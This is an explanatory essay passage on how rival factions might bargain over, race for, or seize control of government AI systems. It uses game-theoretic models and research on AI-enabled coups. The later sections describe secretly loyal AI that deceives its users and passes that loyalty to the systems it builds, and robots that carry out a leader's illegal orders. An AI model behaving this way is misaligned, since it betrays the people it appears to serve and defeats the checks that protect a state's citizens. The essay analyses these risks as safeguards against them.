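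In her model, a leader and a rival bargain over two periods. The leader can give the rival everything the government has now, but can't credibly promise what he will receive later. A powerful post solves this problem by making the rival more dangerous in the second period, so that the leader will have to give him more then. The leader therefore grants such a post only when the rival is already so dangerous that even everything the government has now won't satisfy him. If fighting destroys a tenth of what they are fighting over and the chance of overthrow can be anything up to 90 per cent, the leader shares power only when that chance is currently above about 78 per cent.

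Surprisingly, a leader who is usually weak has less need to share power than one who is only temporarily weak. The usually weak leader's rival can expect good terms later even without a post, so the rival is easier to satisfy now.

Cameroon's first president, Ahmadou Ahidjo, was unpopular when he took office in 1960, and many people saw him as a collaborator of the French. He gave important posts to other members of the elite, and in 1975 he appointed Paul Biya prime minister and constitutional successor. Félix Houphouët-Boigny, a celebrated independence leader, faced few serious rivals in Côte d'Ivoire and left key posts vacant, including the vice presidency. The contrast fits the model, though Meng chose the cases to illustrate it. Cameroon also shows how little a succession rule can guarantee, since Biya became president when Ahidjo retired in 1982 and was still president more than three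 decades later.

Access may not make a leader's promises believable everywhere. Meng and colleagues contrast her work with that of Philip Roessler, who also studies Africa since independence. Roessler assumes that a ruler can easily cheat the rivals he brings into government. In his account, the rivals know this, so they have reason to use their new positions to stage a coup before the ruler acts against them.

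For state AI, Meng's argument suggests that a seat on the council is worth little unless it comes with something like staff who can inspect the system or authority to stop it. Her model also suggests that the head of government's circle is most likely to grant them if its rivals are dangerous now but expect the new system to make them harmless. Such rivals have the strongest reason to act at once, and promises about the future will not satisfy them.

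### When a ruler would rather fight now

Whatever enables a rival to defend its share of power may also help it overthrow the ruler, which is known as the threat-enhancing effect of power sharing. Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, gives the example of Chad, where a 1979 agreement gave the presidency, the vice presidency and the defence ministry to the three main parties in a civil war. The agreement also provided for merging their armies, but before that happened, the defence minister turned his troops on the government, and by 1982 he had won. The agreement may not have been the only cause, since the parties were already fighting before it gave them offices, but the example still gives a ruler good reason to be wary of a similar deal.

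Paine's model explains how this fear can prevent a deal. An opposition group is able to threaten revolt only from time to time. The ruler can buy it off with temporary favours when it does, but it knows that the favours will stop once the threat has passed. Sharing power guarantees it a permanent minimum. It also raises the group's chance of winning any later revolt, so the ruler has to pay more to keep the peace. If Δp is the increase in that chance and m is the fraction of the total that fighting destroys, the ruler is willing to share only if

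Δp(1 − m) ≤ m

Suppose fighting destroys a quarter of the total and the opposition would win 40 per cent of the time today. A ruler who fights now has a 60 per cent chance of keeping the remaining three-quarters, which is worth 45 per cent of the original total on average. If sharing raises the opposition's chance of winning to 60 per cent, the opposition will demand 45 per cent of the total to stay peaceful. That leaves the ruler with 55 per cent, so he shares. If sharing raises the opposition's chance to 80 per cent, it will demand 60 per cent and leave the ruler with 40 per cent, so he does better to fight while the opposition is weak.

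That fight is wasteful. The opposition can expect only 30 per cent of the total from it, and both sides would do better with a deal that gave the opposition 45 per cent and the ruler 55. To get that deal, the opposition would have to promise not to use all of its new strength in later bargaining, but it can't bind itself to that. The weaker side here has the same commitment problem as the winner in the case described earlier, because the deal would make it strong.

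The ruler in Paine's model cares only about his average payoff. If he instead had the square-root utility used in earlier examples, he would value fighting now at 27 per cent of the total and would accept the 40 per cent. Risk aversion therefore favours sharing here, as it does in the early-bargaining view.

Even a ruler who is willing to share power may delay, because an opposition that expects a generous deal later will sometimes accept temporary favours today. The ruler may gamble that it will wait, and the gamble can end in revolt. In an extension of the model where the ruler sometimes gets the chance to cancel a deal, a stronger opposition can also help keep the peace. It is better able to stop him from cancelling, so it may accept a deal it would otherwise reject.

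State AI could make the condition harder to meet. If a faction could seize the government with little destruction, m would be small. If m is a quarter, the ruler will tolerate an increase of up to 33 percentage points in his rival's chance of winning. If m is a tenth, he will tolerate only 11. Joint command of the system might easily increase the chance by more than that. Granting only a veto could also be dangerous, even though a faction can't attack anyone merely by blocking orders. If the security service could forbid the drones to fly, it could ground them while its own officers surrounded the head of government's office.

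### Three factions that can't afford to expel each other

Shared rule can last even if every faction knows exactly how strong the others are, and without anyone having to trust a promise. Suppose three factions have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, and any group can expel the others if its combined strength is greater than theirs. Any two factions could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker. If 4 and 5 expelled 3, for example, 5 would then expel 4. The weaker partner in each pair can foresee this and refuses to take part, so all three keep ruling together.

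Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) develop this logic in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*. They find that under simple majority rule a coalition of three can sustain itself, while a coalition of two generally can't, and infer that three-person juntas or councils should be more common than two-person ones. Their finding also suggests why majority voting may be less dangerous than it looked for the council in the opening case. If two members used state AI to destroy the third, one of them would probably be destroyed next.

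The arrangement ends if the strongest faction grows from 5 to 8, because it then outweighs the other two, who have 7 between them, and can expel both. Command of state AI could cause such a jump. Suppose the AI adds 3 units of strength to whichever faction captures it. The faction with 4 would rise to 7 but still face a combined 8, and the faction with 3 would rise to 6 and face 9, so only the strongest faction could use the AI to end shared rule. If the AI added 7 units, any of the three could use it to rule alone.

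The strongest faction can still be excluded. If a fourth faction with a strength of 10 joins the original three, they outweigh it by 12 to 10. Once it is gone, they have the same reasons as before not to turn on each other, so they can expel it and share what is left. Acemoglu and colleagues likewise find conditions under which the ruling coalition leaves out the most powerful individuals.

Exact equality can also be dangerous. If three factions have strengths of 4, 4 and 5, the two equal factions can safely expel the third, because neither could then expel the other. Yao's *Political Equality, Coalition Formation, and Economic Performance in Autocracies* reaches a different condition by letting factions pay for political support. In that model, a ruling coalition is secure only if all its member groups have similar power, measured relative to the autocrat's. The two models differ on which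 balances last, but in both this depends on relative strength.

The 3-4-5 result also assumes that an expelled faction never returns, that the winners can't divide its strength between them, and that factions can see how strong their rivals are. If 3 and 4 could expel 5 and divide its forces so that each ended up with 6, they would be safe from each other. If one faction had secretly captured state AI, the others might go on treating it as a 5 when it was already an 8.

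Egorov and Sonin (2024) write in *Authoritarian Institutions* that real regimes without well-developed institutions sometimes rest on a balance between factions that can't defeat one another. They add that such factions may fail to create an effective referee. Rival oligarchs would benefit from a leader strong enough to stop them wasting money on their quarrels, but they choose a weak one because a strong one might take their property. Factions could likewise fear a council that really commanded state AI, so they might all agree to create it and then all try to keep it weak.

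### Where force and uncertainty lead to different predictions

Much of the evidence for insurance theory would also fit an explanation based on force. A leader who is likely to lose power usually has rivals strong enough to remove him, and those rivals can also punish him for cheating. Davis found that courts in autocracies were slightly more independent where leaders faced more danger, which could reflect either the leaders' desire for protection or their rivals' strength. The two explanations predict different outcomes only where leaders are unsure of keeping power but rivals cannot punish them, or the reverse.

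| Situation | Insurance and early bargaining | Force |
|---|---|---|
| One faction is dominant and expects to remain so | It keeps control | It keeps control |
| Armed factions are evenly matched and unsure who will lead | They share | They share |
| Armed factions are evenly matched and know who will lead | The leading faction has little reason to share | They share |
| Factions are unsure who will lead, and the losers will be unable to punish the winner | They agree to share | The winner breaks the agreement, or nobody relies on it |

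In the third situation, suppose everyone knows that the faction with a strength of 5 will lead the government for the next 20 years, provided it keeps its allies. It expects no defeat to insure against, and there is no open contest to bargain over. It must still share state AI, because the other two factions could remove it if it didn't. This means it isn't really secure, as a supporter of insurance theory might point out. But the danger comes from how its allies would respond to cheating, so the faction can avoid it just by keeping the deal, whereas a party that has kept every promise can still lose an election.

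The Politburo before the purges and Mexico after 1929 come closest to showing that a balance of strength can sustain sharing, but neither had a succession as predictable as the one considered here. They also don't show what would have happened if the same rivals had been equally strong but certain of the future.

Established democracies look like the fourth situation because a party that loses an election has no army. But it can call on voters, strikers and officials who refuse unlawful orders, so it is less powerless than the table assumes. The new government's usual obedience to courts that protect the losing party is therefore weaker evidence against the force view than it first seems. Meng and colleagues accept that people can come to follow rules as a matter of course, and say that no one has yet explained when rules replace armed threats. This is hard to find out because nobody has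 to carry out a threat that works. If AI replaced enough soldiers and officials, factions could be just as unsure as before about who would win, but the losers would have much less power to punish the winner.

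## When confident factions race to capture AI

Factions that can't enforce a deal may also fail to reach one. In the example of an early bargain, two rivals with even odds each valued a fight over 10,000 units at only 100 units, so almost any split suited both. Those rivals agreed on the odds, but if each is convinced it will win, there may be no split that both prefer to a fight.

### When both sides expect to win

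Suppose the party wing and the security service each put their own chance of winning sole command of state AI at p. As before, the winner gets 10,000 units, the loser gets 1, and an even split would give each side 5,000. With logarithmic utility, each side accepts the split if

4p ≤ log₁₀(5,000), or p ≤ 0.925

This limit comes from Forethought, and the others in the table below come from repeating the calculation for other attitudes to risk and for three factions. When two factions are both above their limit, an uneven split won't help, because they are equally confident and one would get even less than half.

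With three factions there is less room for confidence, since an equal split gives each of them only a third.

| Attitude to risk | Highest p at which two factions split equally | Highest p at which three factions split equally |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility | 0.925 | 0.88 |
| Square-root utility | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Risk-neutral | 0.50 | 0.33 |

A deal to share control is harder to reach when each faction expects to win than when both agree on the likely winner. If two factions with logarithmic utility agree that one of them has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the surplus from a deal is about 6,000 units. If each gives itself a 90 per cent chance, the surplus is about 2,000. With square-root utility, two factions this confident would each demand more than 8,100 of the 10,000 units, so no deal is possible.

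### How well officials judge the odds

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) reports the largest public collection of probability estimates by national security officials. Friedman surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials who were attending four defence colleges and came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. In most groups more than 90 per cent took part, so the results don't just describe officials who were keen to be surveyed.

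Statements that the officials gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. About two-thirds of them would have scored better by answering "50 per cent" to every question. They were, if anything, more overconfident when they made forecasts.

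If faction leaders judge their own prospects in the same way, some will refuse deals they should accept. A leader with square-root utility who felt 90 per cent sure of winning would reject an even split, but would take it after learning that such feelings are right 57 per cent of the time.

But faction leaders may judge their prospects differently. The officials answered the survey quickly and with little at stake, and the questions weren't about their own careers. Friedman also cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which were underconfident, so careful professional work may remove the bias, though this would help only if leaders listened to the analysts. His example of leaders who relied on intuition is the George W. Bush administration, which invaded Iraq assuming that American forces could easily stabilise the country.

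Another of his experiments is closer to the case of two rivals. He asked some officials how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others how likely the reverse was. The two average answers should add up to 100 per cent. Across 280 such questions, they added up to 110 per cent.

Overconfidence of that size would prevent few deals. Two evenly matched factions would each put their chances at about 55 per cent, and would still accept an even split unless they were close to risk-neutral. Even risk-neutral factions would settle if they expected fighting to destroy a tenth of the prize. But people who have spent their careers fighting for power are probably more confident in their judgements about themselves than in their judgements about Boko Haram. In experimental wargames that Dominic Johnson and colleagues reported in 2006, players overestimated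 how well they would do, and the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack.

Friedman gave a random group of officials a short text about how overconfident earlier participants had been. Reading it took two minutes on average and made their estimates significantly more accurate, mainly by making the officials more cautious. A mediator could easily show faction leaders the same text, but this would not be enough by itself, because even the officials who read it did worse on average than someone who always answered "50 per cent".

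Talking may not bring the factions' estimates closer together either. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in 1995 that rivals have private information about their strength and reasons to misrepresent it. For instance, the security service might have a hidden way into the AI system. Revealing it would justify a larger share, but would also let the other factions close it. The service would therefore tell its rivals only that it is confident, which it would say even without the hidden access. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, notes the same incentive in bargaining over a shared AI, where each party gains by exaggerating how well it would do without a deal.

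### Waiting for better terms

Disagreement about the odds would matter less if the factions came to agree while a deal was still possible. Forethought argues that two sides who agree about the odds should bargain as early as possible, because they can expect the surplus from a deal to shrink.

If a faction expected next month's news to raise its estimate of its chances on average, it should have raised that estimate already. Each piece of news will move the estimate up or down, but the average change should be zero. The surplus falls more when the odds become more lopsided than it rises when they become more even by the same amount, so news reduces the surplus on average.

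Suppose the head of government's circle has an 80 per cent chance of beating the security service, and both have logarithmic utility. The surplus is about 8,409 units. Over the next year, news will move the circle's chance to either 95 or 65 per cent, with equal probability. The surplus will then be 3,689 units at 95 per cent or 9,577 at 65 per cent, an average of 6,633.

The side that is ahead may still gain by waiting. If a deal gives each faction its certainty equivalent plus half the surplus, the circle would get 5,789 units today and the service 4,211. If they sign after the news instead, the circle would get either 8,154 or 5,186, a gamble it values at 6,503. The service would get either 1,846 or 4,814, a gamble it values at 2,981. So the circle has reason to hold out for a year, while the service would rather sign now.

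The service loses more from delay than the circle gains, so it can offer the circle enough to sign. If it gives up another 800 units, the circle gets 6,589 and the service keeps 3,411, and both prefer this to waiting. Forethought concludes that concessions of this kind should make an early deal possible even when one side is well ahead.

All of this assumes that both sides share the same estimate. If they don't, each can expect the news to change the other's mind. Suppose the circle and the service are each 90 per cent sure that a trial next month will show that their own engineers are ahead. Both will accept the result, and both agree that whoever is ahead has an 80 per cent chance of winning. Each therefore puts its own chance of winning at 74 per cent today. With logarithmic utility, this is well below the limit of 92.5 per cent, so each would rather split evenly than fight.

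But neither will split evenly today, because each expects to be the stronger one after the trial and values the deal it would get then at about 5,600 units. Together they want about 11,200 units, but only 10,000 are available, so no side payment can close the gap.

The economist Muhamet Yildiz found in *Waiting to Persuade* (2004) that optimism alone need not delay an agreement, but can cause long delays if each side expects the other to learn from experience. In an ordinary negotiation, the two sides lose some time and then settle. The factions might not get the chance to settle, because the event that resolved their disagreement could also put one of them in command.

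### How long the odds might stay open

The time available for bargaining depends partly on how fast AI improves. The most detailed recent estimate for a single company comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, an AI developer, is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

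The pace could increase further. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points to METR's finding that no bottleneck is yet in sight. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI may already be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times faster. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

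A similar change has occurred at OpenAI. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined how well 13 of the company's models predicted unseen computer code after pretraining and before any further training. Since early 2026, the models' error has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum writer gw (2026) offers the less dramatic explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once.

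When AI progresses faster, the same delay matters more to factions. Suppose a council takes two years to negotiate, and the government's systems keep up with the best available. If the pace of progress doubles, those systems will improve as much during the talks as they previously would have in four years. Getting a new model three months before its rivals also gives a faction twice the advantage it once did.

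Faster progress doesn't necessarily make it clear who is ahead. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. A faction with friends inside such a company might therefore know things its rivals could only guess. The odds might stay unclear, and both sides might stay confident, until shortly before one of them won.

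The lead can also change hands. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025, which put each of them in front for a time. If factions' fortunes shift in the same way, the leading faction has some reason to insure itself against falling behind, since its rivals have some reason to hope they can overtake it.

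These findings are about companies, but factions in one government may all buy from the same supplier. In that case, a better model makes control of state AI more valuable but doesn't help predict which faction will gain it. That may depend more on who signs the contract, appoints the administrators or holds the passwords, which benchmarks don't measure.

### Racing when the talks fail

Factions that don't reach a deal may rush to get their own systems running first and skimp on testing, which takes time. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model this choice. Each team gets a random level of capability and chooses how much care to take. The team with the highest capability minus care wins. The more care the winner took, the less likely its AI is to cause a disaster that ruins everyone. Teams take less care when there are more of them and when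 they hate the idea of a rival winning.

Competing teams also take less care when they know more about one another. Suppose two teams regard a rival's victory as no better than a disaster, and luck can affect a team's position in the race as much as care can. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If everyone's capability is public, the chance averages 67 per cent. With three teams, the figures are 67 and 75 per cent. A team that knows it has a large lead can be careful and still win, but leads are usually small, and a team with a small lead has to reduce its care until its rival would gain nothing by being more reckless.

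In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager reach a more mixed conclusion about the effect of information. In their model, a small lead improves a team's chances without guaranteeing victory. Learning about rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous if the teams discover that they are close, but safer if they are far apart, since the leader is then under less pressure and the others have little to gain from taking risks.

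This creates a dilemma, because inspecting each faction's AI programme might help them agree on the odds and make a deal possible, but it could also make a race more dangerous. If the factions learned that they were nearly level and the talks then failed, they might race more recklessly than if they had known nothing. Misplaced confidence could have a small benefit, because a faction that wrongly believes it is far ahead sees less need to skip the tests.

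A state AI system might attack the wrong people or obey nobody. All the factions would want to avoid this, including those that would never share command. They might therefore agree on minimum testing even if they couldn't agree on a council.

### Striking before falling behind

Factions that expect to lose the race may have reason to act before it ends. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell traced several kinds of war to a commitment problem created by large, rapid shifts in power, in which the side growing stronger can't bind itself to keep offering good terms. This can end in a fight without any overconfidence, even when both sides know the odds exactly. In Paine's model of power sharing, the deal itself made the rival dangerous, whereas here one side is getting stronger whether or not they make a deal.

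Suppose control of the government is worth 100 units this year and 900 units over all later years, and fighting destroys a fifth of whatever is at stake. The party wing has a 50 per cent chance of winning a fight this year. That chance will fall to 10 per cent once the circle's new AI system is running. Both factions are risk-neutral.

If the wing fights now, it can expect 400 units. If it waits, the circle can give it at most 100 units this year. After that, the circle could expect 648 units from a fight, so it will leave the wing at most 252 of the remaining 900. Waiting is therefore worth at most 352 units to the wing, so it attacks now. Both sides would be better off with 500 units each, but the circle can't commit to handing over that much later. If the system were going to reduce the wing's chance of winning only to 20 per cent, waiting could be worth up to 424 units, and the circle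 could offer the wing enough to prevent a fight.

Caution also discourages fighting here. If both factions had square-root utility, the wing would value fighting now at only 200 units and would prefer to wait. But even a cautious wing would fight now if its chance was about to fall to 1 per cent and a seizure destroyed only a twentieth of what was at stake, because fighting would be worth 238 units to it and waiting at most 162.

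Those conditions seem more likely between factions in one state than between countries. Countries usually take years to build an army, and their rivals can watch them do it. A faction might gain command of state AI without damaging anything, on the day the system starts working or when an administrator changes a list of authorised users. The losers would have no border to retreat behind, and the winner's police could find them the same day. Rivals may also start to worry about this well before there is anything to seize, as OpenAI's founders did when they argued about who would control the company.

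Factions in one state share a budget, suppliers and officials, so they can slow the shift in power by introducing the system in stages. A country can't usually demand that a rival delay its weapons in this way. If each stage lowered the party wing's chance of winning by only a few percentage points, striking might never be better than waiting. But someone has to enforce the timetable, and the circle might use foreign competition to justify speeding it up.

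Overconfidence makes a strike more tempting. If the wing believed its chance this year was 70 per cent instead of 50, it would value fighting now at 560 units. It would then strike even if it expected its chance to fall only to 20 per cent. The security service might foresee this and act first, although neither had wanted a fight.

### A shared AI that settles the argument

Factions may be able to make a deal without agreeing about the odds. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, ask what two parties with different beliefs should want from an AI they own together. One of their concerns is that countries that can't agree on a joint system will race to build separate ones.

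They look for policies that are Pareto-optimal, which means that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, with each party judging by its own beliefs. They prove that, at every step, such an AI must choose the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂

Here w₁ is the weight the AI gives the first party at the start. P₁ is the probability, under this party's beliefs, of everything the AI has observed since then, given what the AI did. E₁ is the utility this party expects from the action, under its own beliefs. The other three terms are defined the same way for the second party.

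If both parties have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and the weights never change, as in an earlier theorem of Harsanyi's. If their beliefs differ, weight shifts toward the party that predicts better.

Critch and Russell illustrate this with a cake. Alice and Bob each get 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If a robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27, so both prefer this bet to an even split, although neither cares about the color itself.

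Confident factions might like such a bet for the same reason. Two factions with square-root utility that are each 90 per cent sure of winning a fight will refuse an even split. But if each is also 90 per cent sure that a trial will prove it right, both would accept an AI that serves whichever faction the trial favours. Each thinks the trial gives it the same chance of control as a fight would, without anyone getting hurt.

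An AI can settle such bets gradually. Suppose the party wing thinks there is a 20 per cent chance in any quarter that the shared system will uncover a serious plot, while the security service thinks the chance is 60 per cent. They start with equal weights. If the system uncovers no plot in a quarter, the wing's weight doubles relative to the service's, because the wing had given that result a probability of 80 per cent and the service 40 per cent. If it does uncover one, the service's weight triples relative to the wing's.

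| Quarters in a row without a plot | Party wing's share of the weight | Security service's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 89% | 11% |
| 4 | 94% | 6% |

The effect of a given weight depends on the factions' attitudes to risk. If the system can only treat the factions equally or side with one of them, it sides with one when that faction's weight passes 70 per cent with square-root utility, or 92.5 per cent with logarithmic utility. The same limits apply to a faction's chance of winning when it decides whether to accept an even split, because the calculation is the same. The system would therefore side against the security service after two quiet quarters with square-root utility and after four with logarithmic utility.

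Luck alone can produce the same drift. If the true chance of a plot is 40 per cent, halfway between the two estimates, there is a 56 per cent chance that one faction will have more than 90 per cent of the weight after three years. The factions would have agreed to share control, but one of them would probably come close to capturing the AI.

Good forecasting is also a poor reason to give a faction power. The security service might be excellent at predicting plots and still want to use the system to jail its rivals. Under the theorem, the AI has to pay more attention to what a party wants because that party's predictions came true, which Critch accepts is counterintuitive. But unless the parties accept this, they will miss a deal that both prefer.

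A faction might also arrange for its predictions to come true. In the theorem, the parties choose the AI's policy and then leave it alone. Critch and Russell acknowledge that real owners stay in the AI's environment and say future work should deal with this. A security service that gained weight in the AI's decisions every time the system found a plot would have a strong incentive to plant evidence of one. The factions would have to choose bets whose outcomes none of them could influence, which might be difficult when one of them collects the intelligence.

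The theorem also assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees, so it does not cover rivals who are bluffing or hiding what they know. It does not determine the starting weights either. An AI that serves only one party is Pareto-optimal too, so the factions would still have to bargain over those weights.

The factions could try to stop the drift by guaranteeing each side a minimum weight. With square-root utility, a minimum of 30 per cent would make the system treat both factions equally for good. But the bet would then be back to the even split that they were too confident to accept.

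## Whether AI can hold the winner to the bargain

Suppose the three factions agree, while the AI system is still on order, that it will act only on the council's instructions. Two years later, the head of government's circle has filled most of the important posts with its own people and is confident that it could ignore the council. It now gains by breaking the deal unless doing so carries some penalty. A ruler who ignores a court risks rebellion by soldiers, refusal by officials and defeat in elections. State AI could remove these risks for the circle. But the circle would also depend on the system to carry out its orders, and the factions may be able to build one that refuses orders that break the deal.

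### How a winner could do without other people

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways that AI could help a few people seize a state if it surpassed the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. All three would also help the winner of a factional contest break its agreement to share control.

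One option for leaders is to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. Forethought doesn't expect this by default, because there will be pressure for government systems to obey the law. But leaders have legitimate authority over these institutions and good reason to want obedience. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state insists that combat robots obey him as commander-in-chief, while tension with a foreign rival gives the army a reason to hurry. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so the robots carry out some of his illegal orders.

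AI could also be secretly loyal, appearing to serve one party while working for another. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company is the most likely person to arrange this, though an official or a foreign power could do it too. When Forethought published its report in April 2025, training a model to deceive its users took a lot of technical work, and the deception was easy to discover. That could change once AI does most AI research, because fewer people would be watching and a compromised system could pass its loyalty on to the systems it helps to build.

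The last danger is exclusive access, where a few people can use the best AI for planning, hacking or designing weapons and everyone else has something much weaker. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that better software alone will produce as much progress as three years at recent rates in the first four months after AI completely takes over AI research. A faction four months ahead could then be three years ahead in practice, and inspectors with older AI might not understand what they were inspecting.

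These dangers would undermine a bargain in different ways. Rivals can see that the army's robots take orders from the head of government. A secret loyalty would be hidden from them, so the circle could keep attending council meetings and obeying the rules until it broke the bargain. A faction with exclusive access to better AI might leave the shared system alone because it could win without it.

Loyal machines could end the threat of rebellion long before they replaced a whole army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when these could stop other forces from intervening. In the earlier example from Boix and Svolik, governing takes 60 per cent of the power in a country. A ruler who holds 40 per cent falls only if every ally deserts, and one who holds 41 per cent survives even that. Drones that raised a ruler's share from 30 to 41 per cent would therefore be enough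 to stop his allies from removing him.

The winner's own supporters should worry too, since he could later replace them with AI. While he still needs them, they have reason to refuse to help him break the bargain, much as the weaker partner in a coalition of two refuses to help expel the third faction. But this restrains him only if they foresee the danger and he can't buy them off with something he couldn't later take back.

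A winner's power to rule alone would have limits. Forethought's argument depends on AI much more capable than early 2025 systems, and an AI system's loyalty, whether open or secret, matters most once governments and armies rely on AI. A ruler who controlled only one country would still face other countries, which might prevent him from ruling forever.

### A victory with no next term

Stephenson's explanation for why a winning party obeys a court assumes that the party expects to lose some later election. In the earlier example, with square-root utility and even odds, a winner could take 70 units by obeying the court or 100 by ending the arrangement. It obeyed if it gave the next term at least 46 per cent as much weight as the current one.

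AI adds the possibility that the breach also ends the elections. Let v be the chance that a winner who breaks the deal can make its victory permanent and take 100 units in every later term. Let δ be the weight it gives next term compared with this one. It keeps the deal if

δ(1.92 − 5v) / (1 − δ) ≥ 1.63

A breach gives the winner 1.63 in extra utility this term. The court adds 1.92 to each later term, compared with winner-takes-all elections, and the chance of permanent rule adds 5v to the utility of a breach in each of those later terms.

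| Chance that a breach makes victory permanent | Lowest weight on next term at which the winner keeps the deal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 46% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 20% | 64% |
| 30% | 79% |
| 40% | No weight is high enough |

The deal becomes impossible to sustain once that chance passes about 38 per cent. A party that thinks in generations is normally a good partner in a repeated bargain because it values future cooperation. Beyond that point, however, it gains more from a breach than an impatient party would, because a breach could let it rule alone for good, which it values even more than cooperation.

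The winner also acts on its own estimate of v. If leaders are as overconfident as the officials in Friedman's surveys, some of them will break a deal to seek permanent rule and then fail to get it. Their rivals would still have lost the deal.

Past rulers could not make their power permanent, if only because they died. Collective leadership returned to Moscow after Stalin's death, for example. Forethought warns that people who seized power with AI could use it to preserve and pursue their goals far into the future. If a ruler's AI systems kept enforcing his instructions after he died, his associates might have no chance to restore the old rules.

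Some leaders have accepted limits they could have rejected. Most American presidents after George Washington chose not to seek a third term, even before the Constitution forbade it, and the Senate has kept the filibuster, which a simple majority could abolish. Forethought cites both examples and suggests that leaders might also refrain from building personally loyal AI to avoid setting a precedent for their successors. This is the same insurance logic, so it restrains only leaders who expect a successor they can't choose.

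### A system that refuses the order

Courts depend on officials to enforce their judgments, but state AI can stop an order by refusing to carry it out. It could therefore give the losing factions enforcement power that courts have never had.

A simple version needs very little intelligence. Each of the three factions holds a cryptographic key, and the drones fly only if at least two factions sign the order. This would stop the circle from ordering a flight alone, but a signature can't show whether an order is lawful, or whether an operation the circle calls routine is really surveillance of a rival.

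O'Keefe and colleagues propose law-following AI, which is meant to make such judgements. They argue that AI systems can now read and reason about laws in ordinary language, so developers could design them to comply with a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Legal scholars had once imagined that programmers would have to translate a few rules into code. Agents would serve the people who command them only within the law, which would impose duties on the agents directly. If a statute said that only the council could authorise armed force inside the country, the drones should refuse the circle's order because it would be illegal.

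*Law-Following AI 3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, connects this idea to bargaining. It warns that AI agents that ignore the law would undermine agreements between countries, such as a deal between two leading powers not to race to build AGI and to split the economic gains. Such agents would also undermine a bargain between factions, because a faction's promise to respect the council means little if it will later command agents that don't recognise the council's authority.

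Law-following AI protects a bargain only as well as the law does. If the winner controls the legislature, it can abolish the council by statute, and the system will then follow the new law. The factions could require every faction's consent for any change to the council's powers, but the system would then have to disregard any ordinary statute that bypassed this requirement. The factions also can't write rules now for every use of technology not yet invented. The system would have to interpret the bargain in cases they never considered, and a faction that disliked the interpretation might call it a malfunction.

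Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, treat shared control as a technical problem. If it is hard to build one system that several parties can direct together, each has more reason to build its own, and they may end up in a race. They call for research that would make control easier to share. That would help factions reach a deal, but it wouldn't necessarily make it hard for one of them to seize the system later.

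Some developers have also published rules against helping anyone seize power. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models forbids them to assist an attempt to seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, even if Anthropic asks. It explains that such seizures have traditionally needed "many hands", meaning soldiers, officials and others who could refuse, and that Claude should see itself as one of those hands. This directly addresses the fear that AI will replace people who would refuse to take part.

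The rules in Anthropic's constitution for Claude may not apply to the systems that factions would fight over. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models but not some specialised ones, and state AI could well be specialised. Claude is also meant to judge whether power is legitimate by how people obtained it, whether anyone can hold them to account and how openly they act. If two factions both cite their country's constitution, it might not be obvious which one has the legitimate claim.

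The company that writes such rules can change them. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) recounts a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's safety policy no longer committed the company to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Factions would want a stronger guarantee than a supplier's current policy, even if the supplier were sincere.

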